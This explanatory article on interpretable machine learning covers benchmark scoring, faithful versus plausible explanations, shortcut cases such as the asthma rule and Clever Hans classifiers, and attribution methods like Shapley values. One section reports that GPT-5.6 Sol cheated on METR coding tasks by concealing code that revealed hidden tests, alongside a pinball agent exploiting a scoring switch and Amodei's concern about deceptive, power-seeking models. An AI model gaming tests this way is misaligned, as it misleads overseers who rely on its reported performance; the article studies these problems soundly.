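# Interpretable machine learning and why explaining what a model has learned is harder than measuring its performance

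## Measuring performance and explaining a model are different tasks

Researchers in interpretable machine learning, a field of computer science, try to show what a trained model has learned and why it produces its outputs. In machine learning, a computer fits a rule to examples, where a programmer would once have written the rule by hand. Lenders use the resulting models to rate borrowers, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and chatbots run on very large ones. People have measured how often most of these models are right, but explaining how a model arrives at its outputs has proved much harder. This is partly because of the models' size, and partly because researchers can compare outputs with known answers but seldom have anything to compare an explanation with.

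### What a test score measures

A trained model is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a chest X-ray, into an output number, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia. It does this by multiplying and adding, using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with more or less arbitrary parameter values. The computer runs the function on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, then repeats these steps, often millions of times. A simple model may have a dozen parameters, one for each input variable. A neural network, which passes numbers through layers of small computing units called neurons, may have billions, and engineers don't choose any of their values. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei repeated his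 colleague Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, so the description includes his own company's products.

Researchers measure how often a model is right by testing it on examples set aside before training, called the held-out test set. The separation matters because a function with enough parameters can reproduce its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. Test sets shared by many groups are called benchmarks. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they have become the dominant way to evaluate models, and a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the previous best score.

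Suppose the X-ray model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 held-out images correctly, a score of 90%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for estimating how far that score might be from the model's accuracy on an endless supply of similar images: multiply the share right by the share wrong, divide by the number of images, and take the square root. The result is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.003. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way. The calculation uses only the score and the number of images, so the tester can do it without looking inside the model, whether it has twelve parameters or a trillion.

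The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws. If the 10,000 images came from a few hundred patients, they would carry less information than 10,000 independent images. Miller found this problem in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. A correction of the same size would widen the X-ray model's margin to about 1.8 points. This is inconvenient, but statisticians know how to correct for it.

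### What an explanation needs that a score does not

There is no similar procedure for explaining the X-ray model, and the first obstacle is that someone has to choose which question the explanation should answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish global questions, such as which patterns govern how galaxies form, from local ones, such as why a lender rejected a particular application. A good answer to a global question can be useless for answering a local one, and vice versa.

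What makes a good explanation also depends on who needs it and how much time they have. A clinician, who groups diseases into families, may prefer a fairly elaborate explanation that connects with what she already knows, while a hospital ethicist may care only whether the model treats patients acceptably. An explanation used at the bedside has to make sense within moments, but a scientist with a large genetic data set can spend days on one. Whoever explains the model therefore also has to choose a level of detail. A printout of every multiplication in a neural network would account for its output completely and exactly, but it would be too detailed for anyone to use.

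It is hard to check whether an explanation is correct because there are no known correct explanations to compare it with. Radiologists can label 10,000 X-rays as pneumonia or not, but they cannot label them with the network's true reason for each diagnosis. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They argue that nobody can collect labels for correct explanations for much the same reason.

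### Two meanings of interpretability

Interpretability is, roughly, the degree to which a person can understand what a model has learned and why it gives an output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", but concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that researchers used the word in a quasi-mathematical way without agreeing on its meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models by the scheme Lipton proposed.

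Lipton mainly distinguishes between transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent if a person can understand how it works, and he lists several senses of this. In the strictest sense, a person could work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. In a weaker sense, each part only needs to have an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The training procedure might also be transparent, if mathematicians can prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

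A model with a simple form is not always easy to understand. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but a person can't work through it once it has thousands of inputs. Lipton suggests that a small neural network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. Even a weight that a person can read may change meaning when the model's other inputs change. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

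Post-hoc explanations are produced after training, by a separate method or by the model itself, and they need not show how the model works. A program might highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, produce a paragraph of text, or point to past tumours that resemble the present one. Lipton remarks that humans are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense. Nobody can follow the workings of a doctor's brain, and the process she uses to explain a decision may differ from the one she used to make it.

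Researchers held a debate in 2017 over whether interpretability is necessary at all. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that it often isn't, and mention postal-code sorting and ad placement as examples. They argue that the need arises when nobody can completely specify the goal. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason about. A goal is incomplete if, for example, designers might build a clinical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will take the treatment. Lipton similarly argues that people ask for interpretations when the test score doesn't reflect the real consequences of using the model. In hiring, for example, an employer wants productive staff and an ethical, lawful procedure, but can express only productivity as a number to maximise.

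People turn to explanations when they want something from a model that they can't state as a score and test for. It is therefore not surprising that explanations are also hard to score.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed evaluating explanations at three levels of effort. The most demanding, application-grounded evaluation, tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the model's explanations, and the experimenter checks whether the diagnoses improve. A proper comparison also includes explanations written by people, to see how much they help.

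Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but gives them a simpler task, so it doesn't require specialists such as hospital staff. An experimenter might show volunteers an input and an explanation, then ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Volunteers who predict well have learned something about the model.

Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a proxy for interpretability without testing people. A researcher might count the branches in a decision tree and report that a new method reaches the same accuracy with fewer. This is cheap and repeatable, but it depends on earlier experiments showing that people understand the smaller trees better. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which proxies predict success in which real tasks. They suggested finding out by building a large grid of tasks and methods, with a measured result in each cell,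 but admitted that filling it would be expensive.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

None of the three levels tests whether an explanation accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, though most people arguably assume that it does. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it meets this standard and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a developer can train a second program on explanations that people wrote to produce fluent reasons for the first program's decisions. The reasons will sound right because the training rewarded that, but nothing ties them to the computation that made the decisions.

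An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights always misrepresent the model. Such a system would pass an application-grounded test. The test is still useful for measuring whether explanations help users, but passing it is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

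How much this matters depends on how someone uses the explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They extend the warning to transparent models, since the claim that a model's structure explains its predictions also needs to be verified. But they think it is unreasonable to demand strict faithfulness. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a critic can always find such an input. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

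Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, apply this distinction to a recent method from Anthropic. One network turns a language model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a few fragments of English. A second network turns the English back into numbers, and training rewards the pair for producing numbers close to the original list. In the published results, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation. This score measures how closely the numbers match, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an internal state and still wrongly describe what the state does. They would trust an intervention more, where researchers change the internal activity and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. They acknowledge that Anthropic's researchers supported their case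 studies with other methods, but object to treating the reconstruction score by itself as a sign that an explanation is true.

### Why people want explanations anyway

The case for interpretability is really several arguments, which different people hold for different reasons.

Explanations help to find errors. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that two models can behave identically on a test while relying on different mechanisms. One of them may depend on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the available data but fails when conditions change. The standard medical example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. The paper discusses a language task in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On popular data sets, models could often get the answer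 from one of the two sentences alone, so a high score no longer showed that a model had compared them. Later research found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use this shortcut. Researchers had to examine the models to find this out, because the score was compatible with both possibilities.

Amodei's argument concerns safety. He worries that training could give an AI system a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and he thinks that watching its behaviour is a poor way to find out. He compares this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but one would not rely on it. He wants something like a medical scan that would reveal such tendencies from the inside. He cites one exercise as evidence that this is feasible. One team deliberately trained a flaw into a model, and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded,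 some with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but his account does not establish that the tools were necessary. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of having tools by 2027 that reliably detect most problems in models, but in the same essay he worried that AI might advance too quickly for the effort to matter.

Scientists want explanations for a different reason. A model that predicts well may have learned a pattern that nobody has noticed, and researchers would like to know what it is. Amodei mentions models of DNA and protein sequences, whose predictions have improved without giving biologists much insight. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that nobody can write down in advance what would count as knowledge, so a scientist cannot train a model to maximise it. Lipton cautions that models learn associations, and an association may reflect a third factor that nobody recorded.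 An explanation therefore supplies a hypothesis, which researchers still need to test by experiment.

Finally, a person refused a loan may want to know why, and may have a legal claim to know. Amodei notes that opaque models can't be used for mortgage decisions because the law requires those decisions to be explained. When the European Union's new data rules had prompted talk of a "right to explanation", Lipton thought such explanations would be of little use unless people could contest them. An applicant needs reasons specific enough to be shown false, and some way to have the decision changed if they are. Lipton also asked how anyone would prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing", and left the question open.

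These aims can conflict. The refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision, which would be of little help to an engineer searching a whole system for hidden tendencies. Lipton also points out a drawback that enthusiasts tend to overlook. If doctors will trust only transparent models, and an opaque one would save more patients, insisting on transparency could be the wrong choice.

### Performance is hard to measure too

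Measuring performance has its own difficulties. Hardt reports many complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers gradually tailor their models to the test and that good scores often fail to carry over to the real world. A 2026 audit found serious problems with a respected benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems, each taken from a real issue in an open-source project. A model has to change the code so that a set of automatic tests, which it cannot see, all pass. OpenAI published the collection in 2024 after experienced engineers had screened 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each one. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%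 of the 138. Some tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function named `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the problem description. Other tests checked for work that was not in the description, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them, so it shouldn't be extended to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover every problem. The best score at the time was 80.9%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points by Miller's formula, which does not account for faulty tests.

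Scores could also be too high. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some of them from memory, so the test set was no longer properly held out. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible because their descriptions left out details. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

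So a score can be badly wrong, but the engineers could check it by comparing problem descriptions with their tests. Mismatches between the two showed them which problems were faulty and roughly how many there were. Someone who doubts an explanation of a neural network has no such document to check it against.

### A standard for explanations

Without an answer key to check explanations against, Lee and colleagues propose holding them to the standards of a scientific hypothesis, which should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their toy example, a model translates English into Spanish, which has to mark the doctor in a sentence as male or female. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form, but it could be responding either to doctors or to men. If it responds to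 doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which looks like bias, whereas if it responds to men, the model is only expressing what the sentence contains.

Researchers cannot tell the two readings apart on the training data. The claim that the neuron responds to doctors is falsifiable if it rules out some result, such as strong activity on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor. It is reproducible if researchers get the same finding when they repeat the analysis or vary the text. It is predictive if they can use it to work out how the neuron will respond to a sentence about a female doctor before testing one. Lee and colleagues rely on this last requirement, because both readings might hold up when the analysis is repeated, and only their different predictions for new kinds of sentence can decide between them.

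They then rate four families of methods, and none meets all three requirements. Attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each earlier word, fail all three. Concept bottleneck models, which must base their decisions on concepts that experts have labelled, are falsifiable but not predictive. Probing, where researchers train a small program to detect a property from a network's internal activity, does well on reproducibility. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite that activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, fail on reproducibility because the entries depend on the data used to build the dictionary. These ratings are judgements from a position paper, not experimental results, and five of the twelve are "maybe".

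## Cases of accurate models that had learned the wrong thing

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die came out of an American research project of the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals in 23 states. Each record listed 46 variables, including age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and held out the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died.

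The researchers scored each model by the death rate among the patients it rated most likely to survive. Among the 30% or so that any given model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. Across the range of group sizes they examined, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that it would take about 450,000 patients, on average, to show a reliable difference between another model and logistic regression, a standard linear model for estimating probabilities. The scores therefore gave little reason to prefer one model to another, although one had ten parameters and the neural network had about 600.

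### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project, which included Rich Caruana, did not use its neural networks on patients. Another program in the project learned if-then rules, which people could read. From one data set it learned the rule HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

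The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying was true of the patients in the records. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually admitted them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in his lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The rule was therefore accurate on held-out patients too, and a model that used it would get a better test score. But using the rule to decide admissions would be dangerous, because a doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home on the basis of her low predicted risk would be withholding the treatment that had lowered it.

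Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That assumption fails here, but they needed it because their database contained only hospital patients. Ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but they ruled this out as unethical because it would send some severely ill people home.

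The neural networks were the project's most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues report accuracy as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one data set, the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

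The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural network must have found it too. The inference is reasonable, but Caruana and colleagues describe no test that confirmed it. The researchers knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they didn't know about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The team never used the network on patients, so the case is evidence of what models learn from such records, not of harm to patients.

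### A model that people can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model, or GAM. This kind of model has one curve for each input variable. To score a patient, the computer finds the height of each curve at that patient's value and adds up the heights. They extended it with some terms that depend on two variables at once:

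g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g turns p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for the variable xⱼ, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables, which a person can view as a coloured map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The computer fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs of variables that would help explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

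Anyone can check the model's arithmetic by hand. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The age curve adds about 0.35 for a patient of 86, which brings the total to −1.85, or about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises the risk to about 30% or more.

Asthma is either "yes" or "no", so its curve has only two heights. The curve is lower for "yes", and a reader who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous can see at once that this is wrong. They can repair the model by deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it doesn't change the average prediction over the training patients, because the training procedure shifts every term to average zero over them. Redrawing it requires a medical judgement about how much asthma should raise the risk, because the records contain no patients with asthma who were treated at home.

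The readable model, a GAM, was also accurate, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are small. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same records, so the GAM performed about as well as the network.

The team had worried that it had missed other patterns in the 1990s project, and the curves showed that it had. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, probably because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the database recorded normal heart rates as zero, so no patients appeared in that range.

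Reading a model this way has limits. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations, and that the researchers can't tell whether a small jump in risk at age 67 reflects retirement, a change of insurance or chance. Their second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 4,456 terms. The researchers showed only the six that contributed most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. A dangerous term that mattered for only a few patients could easily be missed this way.

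Whether the asthma term is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they receive. A doctor deciding on treatment needs to know how they would fare without that care.

### Horses and a source tag

Photographs are harder to deal with because a single pixel means little and there is no curve for a doctor to read. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object, and both had excellent test scores on classes such as horses, cars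 and trains.

The researchers used input attribution, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the output, and displayed the scores as heat maps. On one horse picture, the neural network's highest scores fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell on the lower left corner, where a tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was characteristic of horses in this collection. The test pictures came from the same collection, so a classifier that relied on the tag would do well on them too.

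Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some pictures to check what the heat maps suggested. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's confidence in the label "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heat maps, because only the tag had changed. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioners.

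Looking at heat maps one by one is slow, so the researchers also had a computer sort them into groups. It found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The classifier relied on a horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one made up of upright pictures and the other of wide ones.

The same procedure exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of other images. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding changed the network's output considerably. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye.

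### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Medical images contain similar clues. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested each on new patients. The table gives the networks' AUCs at each institution, where 1 again means a perfect ranking of patients with and without pneumonia.

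| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at only one of the two large institutions did clearly worse at the other. In Indiana the drop was too small to distinguish from chance, but Indiana supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the estimates there are rough.

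The network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that pooled NIH and Mount Sinai patients, far above its score at either institution alone. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient. To find its AUC, take every pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without. By the image counts that Zech and colleagues report, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH in about 73% of pairs, which this model ranks correctly. In about 25%, both come from the same institution, so the model does no better than chance. It gets the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues ran such a model on the pooled test set and got 0.861.

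A network could use this shortcut only if it could tell where an image came from. The researchers trained one to identify the source, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. They drew heat maps to see which parts of an image revealed the hospital, and the maps highlighted details such as the labels that mark the patient's left or right side.

A network's ability to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did so, so Zech and colleagues varied how common pneumonia was in training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two institutions. When 5% of patients at both institutions had pneumonia, the network did about equally well on pooled test images and on images from Indiana. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the pooled score rose but the network did worse on the Indiana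 images. This is good evidence that the network was using the hospital as a clue, because overall prevalence stayed the same. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they can't identify every other difference between the institutions that might affect the scores. One possibility is the labelling, since people labelled the Indiana images by hand, whereas software labelled most of the others from radiologists' written reports.

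Researchers who built models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays may have run into the same problem. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, Italy, most published papers took their images of people without COVID-19 from a database of children aged one to five. Their COVID-19 patients were not children, so a network could separate the two groups quite well by recognising small ribcages. The Lombardy study gives this as a possible reason for inflated scores but did not test whether those networks worked that way.

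### A score that depended on how the tasks were solved

Programs that act rather than label pictures can also score well in ways their designers never intended. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network that played computer pinball better than people do. Its heat maps showed almost no response to the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real machine would register a tilt and stop play, so the score, though correct under the program's rules, would have been useless for predicting how the network would play on a real table.

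In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR could not settle on a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the results to calculate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

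METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

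METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond what can be measured with tasks of up to a day. When it discarded them, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate was 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

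In the hospital and horse cases, people could agree on the score and still misinterpret it. Here METR had to decide how the model had solved each task before it could calculate the score. It could do this without understanding the network's internal workings, because an evaluator can read the record of a run and find code that extracts a hidden answer. But the figure of 11.3 hours depends on how well METR detected cheating, since any cheating it missed counted as success. METR also warns that if a future model shows less misbehaviour, it might simply have learned to avoid detection.

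### Would broader testing be enough?

A sceptic could argue that these cases call for better tests rather than explanations. The X-ray study gives this view considerable support. Zech and colleagues found the weakness by testing the networks at other hospitals and identified its cause by varying the training data. The heat maps were useful, but the argument does not depend on them.

Still, somebody has to suspect a problem before knowing which data to collect. More photographs from the same source, with the same tags, would not have exposed the problem with the horse classifier. Lee and colleagues observe that shortcuts are hard to spot on test data that resemble the training data, and that researchers often discover them by chance or intuition. Even testing at another site can miss a problem. A developer who trained a network at Mount Sinai and tested it only in Indiana would have seen no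 significant drop in performance, and would not have learned that the network did much worse at NIH.

The asthma rule is harder to blame on too little data, because the records already came from 78 hospitals. If doctors everywhere treat asthmatic patients aggressively, records from another hundred hospitals will show the same pattern. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), in the conference tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the case as an example of a problem that neither more data nor a cleverer algorithm will solve. Exposing the error would require records of asthmatic patients whom doctors had sent home, and Caruana notes that it would be unethical to collect them.

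Cooper and colleagues had suggested a milder trial, in which some doctors, chosen at random, could consult the model and others could not. The result would favour the model if the first group's patients did at least as well and more of them stayed at home. But such a trial compares averages, so if only a small share of the patients had asthma, a few extra deaths among them might not show up. The trial would also have put those patients at risk to look for a danger that someone could see by reading the rule.

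However, explanation alone was not enough in any of these cases. The rule looked wrong only to people who knew some medicine, and the heat map of the horse picture became convincing only after researchers had edited the pictures. Explanations were most useful for suggesting what to test. This is a smaller role than some advocates of interpretability have in mind, but broader testing doesn't fill it because it doesn't show researchers where to look.

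Case reports show that accurate models sometimes rely on the wrong thing, but not how often this happens. Researchers write up a model because they found something interesting in it, and they seldom report how many others they examined without finding a shortcut. Zech and colleagues did count, and found that performance was significantly worse on data from other hospitals in three of five comparisons, but all five involved the same disease and network design.

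It is equally hard to judge from such reports how reliably explanation methods find shortcuts, because a shortcut that everyone overlooks is never reported. Researchers who already had the heat maps overlooked the blue padding, and it would have gone unrecorded if a later analysis had not caught it. To measure how often a method misses a shortcut, researchers would need models whose shortcuts they knew in advance.

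## Testing methods that score a model's inputs

The heat maps that exposed the horse classifier came from input attribution. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to calculate the scores behind such maps. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods and conclude that all of them make assumptions, because each has to define what it means for an input to matter. Gradients, LIME and Shapley values, three of the best-known methods, define it differently.

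### Three ways to score an input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose a lender's model calculates risk as 2 × debt − 3 × income. Raising debt by 0.01 raises the risk by 0.02, so the gradient for debt is 2, and the gradient for income is −3. In a linear model like this one, the gradients are the weights and are the same for every applicant. In a neural network they vary from case to case, but a computer can calculate the gradients for all of a case's inputs in a single backward pass through the layers, even for a large photograph.

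Gradients can mislead when a network is already nearly certain. Small changes to any one pixel then barely move the output, so even the pixels that made the network certain get scores near zero. A method called integrated gradients tries to fix this with a baseline, such as an all-black image. The computer moves from the baseline to the real image in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel:

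IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here S is the output, x is the image, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the model's outputs. The program makes many altered copies of one case, for example by greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the outputs from which patches are present, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The coefficients of the simple model are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

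Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The user has to choose how to alter the copies and how quickly the weights should fall off.

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper on game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. To apply them to a model, start from a baseline and add the inputs one at a time. Record how much the output changes as each input joins, then average each input's changes over all possible orders. The formula is

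φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The function v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the real case and the output for the baseline.

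Seven inputs have 128 subsets, so a computer can try all of them, but twenty inputs have over a million. Programs such as KernelSHAP therefore usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, using a LIME-style regression with special weights.

Handling absent inputs is harder, because most models require a number for every variable. The program can fill the gap with a fixed baseline value, with values from other cases, or with values that typically accompany the inputs that are present. Filling a patient's record with values from other patients can produce an unrealistic record, such as one for a pregnant 86-year-old, and nobody knows whether the model's output for such a record means anything. According to Sarpong and Commey, the last two methods give the same Shapley values in general only when the inputs are statistically independent.

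### The same scores for "and" and "or"

One hypothetical lender refuses applicants who have both a low income (A) and large debts (B), so its model computes "A and B", where 1 means refusal. A second lender refuses applicants who have either, so its model computes "A or B". An applicant with a low income and large debts is the input (1,1), for which both models output 1. The baseline is (0,0), an applicant with neither, for which both models output 0.

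An input's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over every order in which the inputs can be added. For "A and B", the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second input is added, so that input gets all the credit. For "A or B", the first input raises the output to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so A and B each have a Shapley value of ½ in both functions.

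Although the two models' Shapley values are identical, removing one input from the applicant's case leads to different decisions. If she pays off her debts, the first lender accepts her and the second still refuses.

Other methods can distinguish the two models, depending on the user's choices. LIME's scores depend on how the four combinations of A and B are weighted. With equal weights, it gives the same halves as Shapley values, but if the distant case (0,0) has almost no weight, it gives the same scores as removing one input at a time. Gradients don't exist for a strict yes-or-no rule, but they do for smooth versions of the two models, x₁x₂ for "and" and x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ for "or".

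| Method | Scores for "A and B" | Scores for "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| LIME, all four cases weighted equally | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| LIME, almost no weight on (0,0) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Removing one input at a time | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
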